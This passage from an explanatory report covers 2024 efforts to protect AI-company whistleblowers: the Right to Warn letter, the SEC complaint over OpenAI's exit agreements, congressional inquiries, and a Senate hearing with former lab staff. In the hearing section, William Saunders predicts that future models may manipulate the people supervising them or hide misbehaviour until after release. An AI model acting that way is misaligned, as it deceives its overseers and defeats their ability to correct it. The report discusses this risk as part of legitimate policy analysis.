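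OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it also said staff could already raise concerns through an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. The hotline had opened in April, and the committee was about a week old. As OpenAI described them, neither gave staff a route to a regulator or an independent organisation. Ziegler told CNN, in *OpenAI insiders' open letter warns of 'serious risks'* (2024), that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

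Reporting to the board under one's own name could be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, said OpenAI's human resources staff gave him an official warning for sharing a memo about poor security with the board. OpenAI later fired him after accusing him of leaking information. He said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. Mowshowitz had seen no denial of this account when he wrote about it in June, but it is only Aschenbrenner's side. An anonymous channel would help in such cases, although colleagues in a small team may be able to tell who wrote a report from its content.

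**Open criticism.** Under the third principle, a company would support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns about its technology with anyone, including the public, as long as they protected its trade secrets. The engineer could have told a reporter that managers had allowed one week for tests that needed four, because that information, though confidential, would not help a competitor build anything. OpenAI's exit agreement would have forbidden such a statement.

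Saunders also wanted companies to follow the spirit of this principle. He gave the hypothetical example of a company that violates it by encouraging staff to post honestly about its safety work and then quietly reprimanding those who post anything negative.

The fourth principle, the most contentious, was that a company would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". The letter accepted that staff should avoid unnecessary disclosures, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, they should try it first. Until then, it said, they should be free to go to the public.

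Saunders read this principle as covering all confidential information related to a concern, and he counted trade secrets as confidential information. He gave the example of an employee who uses the anonymous channel, hears nothing within the 30 days her company allows for a reply, and then tells a reporter only what she has to. The engineer leaving OpenAI had no channel that met the letter's standard, so she could have gone public at once.

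Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection but called this version "obviously crazy". He wrote that disclosing a leading laboratory's secrets could be dangerous, and that the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to do it on their own judgement. He also worried that it would damage trust inside the companies, whose leaders had let employees discuss AI catastrophe in public provided that they kept confidential information to themselves. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might later expose what they heard.

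Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues included her in product launch discussions, even though they knew she might raise an ethical concern and delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience addresses only part of Achiam's objection, since she was describing criticism inside the company. TIME noted a different weakness in his argument, that it depends partly on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly.

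"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, because the principle covers only risk-related information, and under it staff should not disclose more than necessary. It also gives companies a reason to build a good channel, since staff would then have to use it first. But the signatories did not say who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed. An employee who disliked the answer she got could claim that the process had failed, and her employer would disagree.

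Mowshowitz supported the other three principles but thought this one went too far. He considered it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people for raising the alarm, but he did not think companies could credibly promise never to retaliate. He thought an employee who faced a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences.

### Promises instead of a statute

The letter asked companies to commit to the four principles and did not ask Congress to pass a law. VentureBeat wrote that the signatories wanted companies to "voluntarily agree" to them. The 2025 bill would instead impose duties on employers whether or not they agreed.

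Some of the people behind the letter also wanted legislation. Saunders wrote, "These are principles, not laws", and added that they described the direction the signatories wanted both laws and company policies to take. The NZ Herald reported that Kokotajlo's group called on lawmakers to regulate the industry, and Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was considering "legislation, or litigation".

Asking the companies first made sense. A chief executive could adopt the principles within days, whereas Grassley had been trying to fix the Dodd-Frank Act since 2019. A company could also promise more than Congress was likely to require, such as tolerating the publication of some of its secrets.

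The request fits awkwardly with the signatories' own argument. They doubted that all companies would share information about risk voluntarily, yet asked them to voluntarily protect the people who would share it. This is less of a problem if a company writes the promise into its contracts, because former employees could then rely on it in court. A press statement, or a policy the company can rewrite, gives them much less legal protection.

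Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests, doubted that large technology companies would accept and enforce such terms. She told TechRepublic that this was about as likely as society holding computer engineers accountable the way it does structural engineers. She thought public pressure on company boards or withholding investment might achieve more than an open letter.

### How the laboratories responded

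Google declined to comment to the New York Times, and DeepMind did not respond to TIME. OpenAI's statement did not commit the company to any of the four principles.

In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which it said had long been in place. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, reports that the policy prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI cautioned that the protection against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. By October, OpenAI had also faced a complaint to the SEC and questions from senators, so the letter was at most one reason for publishing the policy.

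Anthropic had also used nondisparagement agreements. In July 2024, after a public discussion of them, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. On his account, an employee who refused to sign might have lost severance pay, but was still in a much better position than someone leaving OpenAI.

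McCandlish said Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said the company would not enforce them in existing agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so. He said he regretted that some agreements had been unclear on that last point. One person who had signed replied that their agreement was clear and explicitly forbade them to discuss its existence or terms. In a follow-up, McCandlish said he was not claiming that Anthropic had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement, and that the company would honour its own obligations under mutual ones.

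If Anthropic began removing the terms on 1 June, it did so two weeks after Vox's first story and three days before the letter appeared. The controversy over OpenAI's exit agreement might therefore explain the decision, but the letter's publication cannot. Anthropic announced the change only in July, after people had begun asking about its contracts.

Askell said Anthropic also had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. Reports went by default to McCandlish, who was then responsible for the policy, but could go to the board instead. The hotline met part of the second principle, but it did not send reports to a regulator or an independent organisation.

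The differences between companies persisted. AIWI cites a January 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, which rates companies on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety problems. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. A zero means a company had disclosed no such protection, which does not prove that it silences its staff.

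When Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman in July, they said the "right to warn" letter announced that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words come from Kokotajlo's resignation email, not the letter, which addressed the whole industry and accused no company by name. Grassley cited the letter in a footnote when he wrote to Altman on 1 August.

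## The complaint to the SEC and Grassley's inquiry, July and August 2024

The Right to Warn letter asked AI companies for new promises. Within a month, one or more current or former OpenAI employees had asked the SEC to enforce Rule 21F-17, which predated OpenAI. Grassley soon had a copy of their lawyer's letter to the SEC, and by 19 July his staff were asking OpenAI for records.

### The complaint and the letter

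Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, thought existing state law might already protect AI developers who warned the authorities of a catastrophe. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) said his firm had filed a formal complaint for "one or more employees or former employees". The firm asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's NDAs and any misconduct the NDAs might have deterred staff from reporting. On 1 July 2024, Kohn followed the complaint with a seven-page letter urging Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair, to investigate immediately.

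Only the letter became public. The Washington Post reported on it on 13 July, and Grassley's office shared it with the press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter is easy to confuse with the complaint, and Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, did so in the title of its press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), although the release explained that the details of the complaint had to stay confidential.

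Kohn listed violations in the letter, but the agreements meant to prove them were exhibits to the complaint. Outsiders judging the allegations can compare his list only with the exit papers that Vox posted in May, which may not be the same documents.

### The four allegations

Kohn alleged that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. If an employee believed that OpenAI had lied to investors about its revenue, telling the SEC would be a derogatory statement to a third party. Without an exception, she would have to worry about losing her equity units before she contacted anyone. Because the SEC's rule forbids any action to impede a report, OpenAI could have broken it just by having her sign the agreement.

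The redacted exit contract that Vox posted counts against this allegation, because clause 5 allows the employee to give information to state and federal agencies even if the rest of the contract forbids it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported the claim in stronger terms, saying that the agreements prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC about violations, which the redacted contract does not do. Kohn's clients may have given the SEC older versions, or the agreements that staff signed when they joined.

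He also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. If the exhibits support this, it is a plain breach of the rule, because an employee who asks permission to report the company reveals the plan to report it. The SEC had dealt with the same problem in its first case under the rule, which Kohn's firm brought to it. In 2015 it sanctioned the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, and KBR agreed to tell staff that they did not need its general counsel's permission to contact a government agency. The SEC sanctioned KBR even though the company had agreed to correct the wording, and Kohn thought this was a reason not to excuse OpenAI because of its changes in May.

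Another allegation concerned clause 10 of the exit papers, which required employees to keep the agreements themselves secret. If a contract breaks an SEC rule, the contract is the main evidence of the violation, and a promise to keep it secret would hide that evidence from the agency. Kohn cited a January 2024 case in which J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million over agreements that required clients to keep even the agreements' existence confidential. Clause 5 again weakens the allegation against OpenAI, at least for employees who had that version of the papers and read it closely enough to see that clause 5 overrode clause 10.

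The remaining allegation was that OpenAI made employees give up whistleblower awards, and the posted contract supports Kohn on this point. Clause 5, which lets an employee talk to an agency, also makes her waive any money she might recover as a result.

In the SEC's view, waiving an award is an obstacle to reporting, even though the employee can still report, because Congress created the awards to persuade people to take the risk. A whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of what the agency collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. If the SEC collected $20 million from a company that had misled its investors, the employee who exposed it could receive between $2 million and $6 million. OpenAI's exit agreement put an employee's units at risk and also took away an award that might have made up for losing them.

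### Why the rule reached a private company

OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, but the rule applies to any person, and the SEC had recently enforced it against a private company over a similar waiver. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska. For three years Monolith had used separation agreements that let departing employees file claims with government agencies but required some of them to waive any whistleblower award. Monolith paid $225,000. In setting that amount, the SEC considered that the company had already notified the former employees who signed.

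Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023) advised companies to review every document they gave employees, because the SEC had also brought cases over codes of conduct, ethics manuals and training materials. So even if OpenAI had corrected its exit papers in May, the agreements that new staff signed could still have been a problem.

A later case involved terms even closer to those in OpenAI's contract. In May 2026 the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over separation agreements that allowed former staff to take part in investigations but barred them from receiving awards. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that 148 people had signed, which suggests a fine of $1,000 per contract.

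Monolith settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and Foot Locker settled without admitting them, so neither case led to a court ruling on whether waiving an award impedes a report. OpenAI could have contested the point, though few companies would think that worthwhile when the penalties are this small.

### What the whistleblowers asked for

Kohn asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for all its improper agreements. He also wanted the company to hand over every contract containing an NDA, to tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC, and to correct the "culture of secrecy" it had created.

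At Foot Locker's rate, a company with 1,000 unlawful agreements would pay $1 million. Investors had valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024, so a fine of that size would have had little effect on it. The notice to employees could have achieved more. OpenAI had written to its former staff in May to release most of them from their nondisparagement clauses, but they would not have learned from this that they could also report the company to the SEC or claim an award for doing so. Monolith had told its former employees about awards, and KBR had agreed to contact people who had signed its confidentiality statement, so the SEC had already obtained the kind of notice Kohn was asking for. It is less clear how the agency would have enforced an order to change a company's culture.

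He also suggested that OpenAI might have broken criminal obstruction of justice law. The statute he cited punishes anyone who knowingly harms a person, for instance by interfering with their job, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. This charge was much weaker on the public facts, because the statute covers retaliation for past reports, not contracts that discourage future ones, and nobody had publicly identified an OpenAI employee who suffered for talking to law enforcement.

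Much of the letter was about the dangers of AI, but the rule Kohn relied on protects only reports of possible securities violations. He connected the two through an October 2023 executive order on AI, in which President Biden told agencies to enforce existing laws against harms from the technology. The order could give the SEC a reason to treat an AI company's contracts as urgent, but could not extend the rule to warnings about dangerous models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

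### OpenAI's answer and the SEC's response

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded in July that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". This addressed one of the four allegations but left open whether employees had needed consent to talk to the authorities, whether their agreements were still secret and whether they had to give up their awards.

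No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. That is only weak evidence that the agency thought the complaint unfounded, because it normally keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without announcing it. Gensler left in January 2025, and the SEC's priorities have changed since. According to Morrison Foerster, Foot Locker's penalty was much lower than many earlier penalties for similar violations, which dated from years when the enforcement staff seemed particularly concerned with the rule. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still act on contracts that people signed in the spring of 2024.

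### The hurried tests of GPT-4o

On 12 July, the day before its story on the letter to Gensler, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hurried the safety tests of GPT-4o, which it released in May. In his later letter to Altman, Grassley summarised the report as saying that the safety team had sped through tests designed to prevent the model from causing catastrophic harm so that OpenAI could meet a launch date it had set itself. OpenAI defined catastrophic risk to include hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the deaths of many people.

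An OpenAI representative had told the Post that the company "squeezed" the tests into a week, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a later Post story. A former employee called the work "rushed and not very solid". OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

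Both sides therefore agreed that the tests were rushed, but disagreed about whether that had made them worse. OpenAI later told senators that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts on the model's risks. That is evidence that it sought advice widely, but not that the safety team had enough time to use it. The report did not establish that GPT-4o was dangerous. A week may be enough to test a model with only modest abilities, although nobody can be sure before testing that its abilities are modest.

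A month earlier, Hilton had imagined almost the same situation, with a safety team given too little time to finish its tests. OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 to test its models before release, but the promise was voluntary, so breaking it was not illegal. An employee who reported the hurried tests to the SEC would have had to show a connection with securities fraud, for example that OpenAI had told investors the tests were complete when they were not. The Post's sources went to a newspaper instead, and neither Rule 21F-17 nor any other federal whistleblower law described so far would clearly have protected them for doing so.

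### The five senators

On 22 July five senators wrote to Altman with twelve questions and asked for answers by 13 August (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They were the Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner and the independent Angus King. The senators cited Vox's reporting on the exit agreement, the New York Times story on the Right to Warn letter and both of the Post's July stories. Schatz later cosponsored the 2025 bill.

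Most of the senators' questions were about safety and security, such as how OpenAI would keep foreign adversaries from stealing a model and whether it would let the government test its next model before release. Four dealt with employees. The senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements. They asked whether it would also remove other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from share sales, a threat Saunders said he still faced. They also asked how staff could raise concerns about safety and cybersecurity, and whether any had raised concerns about OpenAI's own cybersecurity. Finally, they noted that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers required strict policies against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

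Jason Kwon replied on 31 July, two weeks early. He said OpenAI would not enforce nondisparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI had announced this exception in May. Bourgeois told Grassley a day later that OpenAI had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees", but did not mention the exception.

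Kwon also said OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research over several years. OpenAI had originally made that promise to the superalignment team, but Altman described it on X as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". The 20% could then include routine work on making current products safe, so OpenAI could meet the target while devoting less computing power to the problem that Sutskever and Leike had worked on.

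Altman added that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models, early access to its next major model. This answered one of the senators' safety questions more directly than anything the company had said about its contracts.

### Grassley's letter of 1 August

Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI's staff on 19 and 29 July and asked for records both times. His spokesperson, Clare Slattery, said they wanted the company's past and current employment agreements and that OpenAI had not provided them by the beginning of August. On 1 August Grassley sent Altman his questions in a letter, which he made public.

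Grassley began with the complaint to the SEC. He wrote that he had obtained a copy of Kohn's letter and was concerned that OpenAI's agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". He also mentioned his own record on NDAs, the Right to Warn letter and the Post's two July stories. He summarized the Right to Warn letter rather loosely, as a demand by OpenAI employees that companies exempt staff from their NDAs. Two signatories were from Google DeepMind, however, and the letter generally allowed companies to keep protecting trade secrets.

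Grassley's stated concern in the letter was that a secrecy agreement might stop someone from reporting wrongdoing to the government, an issue he had pursued with federal agencies for decades. The letter does not mention vested equity or Vox's reporting, the matters that had caused the scandal in May. This suggests that the SEC complaint did more to prompt his inquiry than the threat to employees' equity did. However, the two are hard to separate because some of the contract terms Kohn complained about were in the same exit papers as that threat.

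Grassley asked three questions and wanted answers by 15 August.

Grassley asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, nondisparagement and nondisclosure agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. His staff could have used the contracts to check each of Kohn's allegations, including the alleged waiver of awards, which Wong's statement did not clarify.

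Grassley next asked how many requests OpenAI had received since the start of 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each disclosure. This was a test of the alleged consent requirement. A list of refusals would have been damaging, but a low number of requests would have been hard to interpret, because employees would not have asked if they feared the company or if they knew their rights and went straight to the SEC.

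Finally, Grassley asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced over the same period, and the basis and outcome of each. The SEC would probably not have told him about an open investigation, but OpenAI could have if it knew of one.

Grassley devoted much of the letter to the hurried tests of GPT-4o and said he wanted to oversee OpenAI's "safety protocols and NDAs", but none of the three questions was about the model. He used the tests to show why employees needed to be free to speak, which supported the case for a new law even though the existing rule did not cover the example.

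Grassley signed as the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Budget Committee. He could not issue a subpoena on his own in that position, so OpenAI could decide how much to tell him.

OpenAI first responded through the press and social media. Bourgeois said that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that OpenAI had updated its documents. Altman wrote the same day that in May the company had voided the nondisparagement terms and the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity, which he said it had never done. His statement on equity went further than the May notice to former staff, in which OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's units but did not say it was giving up the power to do so.

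These statements partly answered Grassley's question about the contracts but did not include the copies he had requested or the numbers of employee requests and SEC investigations. The Press Herald's report appeared two weeks before his deadline, so it does not show whether OpenAI sent him the rest later. Grassley's office listed the August letter as background in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which promoted the 2025 bill.

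### Warren and Trahan

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent Altman a longer letter dated 8 August and asked him to reply by 22 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). They wrote that the Right to Warn letter had appeared "last month", so they probably drafted much of their own letter in July.

Warren and Trahan questioned Kwon about his reply to the five senators. He had written that OpenAI's employee handbook now allowed staff to report to any government agency, and that the company had sent employees a further notice and updated its documents in July. Warren and Trahan repeated Kohn's four allegations and asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. OpenAI's position was weak on this point because a company can usually rewrite a handbook whenever it likes, and an employee who has signed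 a contract requiring consent may not want to risk her job or her units by relying on the handbook's more generous terms.

They also wanted information about the anonymous Integrity Line, including how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. Without this information, outsiders could not tell whether employees trusted the line. Kwon had said it opened in March 2024, but OpenAI later gave the date as April.

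Warren and Trahan strengthened one point in the case Kokotajlo had made in June. They noted that Microsoft had reversed itself after first denying his account of the Bing tests in India.

Warren and Trahan also asked about Altman's private investments, which neither Grassley nor the five senators had raised. Altman reportedly held at least $2.8 billion in other companies, some of which did business with OpenAI. His stake in the social network Reddit rose by $69 million when OpenAI announced a partnership with it. Warren and Trahan argued that such interests might give him a reason to release products quickly despite safety concerns, though they did not show that this had happened with any product. In their view, an executive with conflicting interests is a poor judge of employees' warnings, so employees need to be able to take those warnings to someone else.

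Warren and Trahan's letter was the only one of the three from members of Congress to raise the possibility of new legislation. They said they wanted to learn whether Congress needed to intervene to protect people who warned of harm from AI. They listed whistleblower bills they had introduced, including the 2023 SEC reform bill that Warren had sponsored with Grassley. They also cited the letters from Grassley and the five senators as evidence of growing concern in both parties.

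### The policy OpenAI published

OpenAI published its whistleblower policy in October 2024, after telling Congress about it. Under the policy, staff could report concerns to the SEC or to any other agency "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations" (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if it proved unfounded, and forbade its personnel to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously.

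The policy was broader than federal law in one useful way, because it counted any violation of "laws, regulation, or company policies" on the safe development, testing or use of AI as a safety concern. An employee who thought OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework could therefore report this internally and claim the policy's protection, although no statute required the company to have a framework.

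But OpenAI sent complaints about business decisions, including the timing of product launches, to the team responsible for the decision. Suppose an engineer objected that one week was too short to test GPT-4o. If she could name a company rule that the schedule broke, her complaint counted as a report of misconduct, which OpenAI promised to investigate. Otherwise, it might go to the people who had set the schedule, even if she thought the schedule was dangerous.

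On a strict reading, the promise about agencies also did not cover an employee who went to Grassley or the AI Safety Institute. Congress is not an agency, and the institute evaluated models without enforcing any law. The policy contained nothing about whistleblower awards, so it left unclear whether OpenAI still asked departing staff to waive them.

AIWI noted that OpenAI published the policy after the revelations about its nondisparagement clauses, when other AI companies had not published theirs. Given that timing, the controversy probably contributed to the decision, but the timing doesn't show how much of the effect came from the press rather than the SEC complaint or the letters from Congress.

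OpenAI revised the policy in January 2026, after AIWI and a group of experts reviewed the earlier version and sent the company their criticisms. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) treats concerns about the technology's possible effects on safety or society on the same terms as complaints about business practices or workplace behaviour. AIWI called it the most comprehensive policy among the leading AI companies in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, a restriction that OpenAI (2026) justified by the technology's importance to national security. The law determines which disclosures are protected, and The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose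 trade secrets.

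## Former laboratory staff before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, September 2024

On 17 September 2024, four people who had worked at AI companies testified publicly before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member.

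Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned. William Saunders, who had signed the Right to Warn letter by name, had spent three years at OpenAI on what became the superalignment team and had resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had founded Google's Ethical AI team and now worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but she spoke for herself. David Evan Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. Blumenthal said that all four had left their companies over safety, though at the hearing only Saunders gave that as his own reason.

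The subcommittee had reasons beyond OpenAI's contracts for calling the hearing, which the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* announced as its sixth on AI in that Congress. Whistleblowing had already come up at a hearing Blumenthal and Hawley held on 12 September 2023, eight months before Vox published its story about the exit agreement (Reeves, 2023, *Experts Highlight Need for Whistleblower Protections in Senate Hearing on AI Regulation*).

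The letters that members of Congress sent OpenAI in July and August had relied on newspaper reports and an anonymous complaint. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Blumenthal put the four witnesses under oath and entered their written testimony in the record. A witness who knowingly lies under oath can go to prison, so the witnesses' accounts of what they saw carry more weight than an anonymous quotation. But much of their testimony was forecasts, which an oath does not make more reliable.

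### What Saunders said about OpenAI

Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told the subcommittee that AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. Part of his evidence was OpenAI's o1 model, announced a few days earlier. He said it had won a gold medal in an international computer science competition that its predecessor would have failed to qualify for. Saunders had trained for the same competition for years in high school, and the model did better than he had.

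He also said that o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A developer that doesn't test rigorously might release a model without noticing such an ability. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of these tests, but said the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

Later in the hearing, Saunders explained that OpenAI would start telling customers a product would ship by a certain date, and the amount of safety work then depended on the time left and on office politics. An OpenAI representative had given a similar account of GPT-4o, saying the company "squeezed" its tests into a week, but Saunders was describing a general practice. He had left three months before GPT-4o came out, so he did not witness that case.

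His most specific charge was that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He told Blumenthal that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", and that the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that made more work for researchers.

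Saunders gave no dates or documents for this charge, and he did not claim that anyone had stolen a model. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board about poor security gives the charge some support. The law offered little to staff who knew of the weaknesses, because an engineer who wanted to report them to the government in 2023 would have struggled to name a law that OpenAI was breaking.

Saunders said that nobody knew how to keep AGI systems safe and under control. Developers train current models by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing, and he expected future models to find ways to manipulate the people supervising them or to hide misbehaviour until after release. The superalignment team was supposed to solve this problem but "had to figure it out as we went along". By September the team no longer existed, and its leaders had resigned after what he called a struggle for resources.

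He wrote that he resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". At the end of the hearing he estimated at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, though he thought it would probably take longer. He objected that OpenAI was not preparing for this possibility, which he said many of its own staff talked about.

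### Protection for people who speak out

Saunders appended the Right to Warn letter to his testimony. In June he and the other signatories had asked companies for voluntary promises, but he was now asking Congress for "a clear point of contact, and legal protections for whistleblowing employees". He did not say in his written statement what those protections should cover, and explained it only near the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal invited the witnesses to say more about whistleblowers.

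Saunders answered by describing OpenAI's exit agreement and said that anyone who refused to sign it risked losing their equity. He added that employees could not tell anybody they had signed, a broader restriction than appears in the redacted contract Vox posted. He did not mention that OpenAI had dropped most of the nondisparagement clauses in May, so a senator unfamiliar with the matter might have thought they were still in force.

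The contract made no exception for voluntary statements to Congress, so before OpenAI released its former staff, criticism like this in a Senate hearing might have given the company grounds to claim his units.

Saunders then told Blumenthal that protection should cover a suspected harm or risk to society, not only "a suspected violation of law." An engineer who reported that managers had cut short the tests on a dangerous model would qualify, even if nobody had broken a law. Saunders's definition was looser than the "substantial and specific danger" standard for federal employees. Almost any product poses some risk to society, so a law using his definition would need a similar threshold.

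He also wanted employees to know whom to contact, since it was unclear which parts of the government had both the expertise to understand a report about AI and the power to act on it. A ban on retaliation would protect an engineer after she spoke to an official, but it would not help her find one who could tell whether she was right.

Mitchell (2024) was more pessimistic about existing protections, arguing in *Written Testimony* that it is "trivial" for a company to punish a whistleblower and claim a different reason, because most American employers can dismiss staff at will. She said this made whistleblower protections "virtually meaningless, as far as I can understand". That is too strong where a statute applies. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed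 her anyway. But such statutes covered few of the reports that concerned the witnesses, so Mitchell was close to right about AI staff.

She asked for a government-supported body that technology workers could report to, as people in finance can report to the SEC. Reports could cover harmful development practices and false statements to the public. She told the senators she had to teach herself when reporting a problem would break her NDA. She wanted an agency she could have called with a hypothetical question before deciding anything, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff at orientation. Without such help, she said, an employee faces the company's lawyers alone and may lose the income she needs to hire her own lawyer.

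*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) calls for a law that gives AI employees a clear way to report dangers that current whistleblower statutes leave out. Toner told Blumenthal that the main problem was that many worrying practices were legal, and that an employee did not want to guess whether her concern was "enough of a financial issue that the SEC would cover me". Kohn's clients, by contrast, had a specific SEC rule to rely on when they took their complaint about OpenAI's contracts to the SEC two months earlier.

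Harris did not answer the whistleblower question, but his main argument was relevant to it. He told the senators that voluntary self-regulation, which the Right to Warn letter had requested, does not work. As an example, he said that Facebook chose in 2018 to show its users fewer viral videos. TikTok took the audience, and Facebook and Instagram later brought similar videos back to compete. A company that let its staff publish unflattering facts might likewise worry about competitors that did not.

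### Licensing, audits and transparency

The witnesses spent most of the hearing on proposals that would regulate the companies directly. A whistleblower law would only stop an AI company from punishing an employee who reported what it did, without restricting how it tested its models.

Saunders asked Congress to require outside testing of models before and after release, with the results shared, and to create an independent oversight organisation. Toner, who had the longest list, wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their training data, safety tests and incidents, and a federal authority to license auditors. She also proposed more money for research on measuring AI, faster government hiring of experts and clearer rules on who pays when AI causes harm. Mitchell asked mainly for research funding and for documentation that auditors could inspect, under a confidentiality agreement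 if necessary. Harris supported licensing for AI companies, liability for their products and hidden markers that identify AI-generated content.

Blumenthal and Hawley had already drafted a framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal said that afternoon that it included licences, an independent oversight body, rules on disclosure and watermarks, and liability for harm. He did not mention whistleblowers in his summary.

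Toner connected the two sets of proposals when she said that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Suppose Congress required four weeks of safety tests before a company could release a powerful model, and managers allowed only one week. A California engineer who told a government agency would be reporting a suspected violation of law, which the state's Labor Code already protected. Without the testing rule, she would need a statute that protected reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. Congress could therefore help her by regulating the tests or by widening the definition of a protected disclosure. The second is probably easier to pass, since legislators would not have to agree on how long the tests should last.

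Whistleblower protection is less effective if employees don't know what is happening. Mitchell said that companies usually leave their responsible AI staff "out of the room" when they make critical decisions about a technology. Achiam had feared that a right to go public would get safety researchers excluded from sensitive meetings. By Mitchell's account, many were already absent from such meetings, although Askell had described the opposite at Anthropic.

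### How the senators responded

Blumenthal was the only senator who asked about whistleblowers. After Toner spoke, he repeated her point that failing to build safety features into a product may be legal, and so may fall outside "a strict reading of whistleblower laws", even if it is unethical and harmful. He called this point very important, then moved on to how companies pay and promote their staff. He did not say he would propose a bill on whistleblowers.

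He had earlier asked Toner what she meant when she wrote that internal guardrails are fragile "when money is on the line". She cited reports of the Microsoft tests in India that Kokotajlo had described in June, and said the tests had given tens of thousands of users access to GPT-4. Toner had been on OpenAI's board at the time and called the episode a "breach", so the senators now had a second named source who treated it as fact. She also cited the hurried launch of GPT-4o, but she had left by then and knew about it only from reports.

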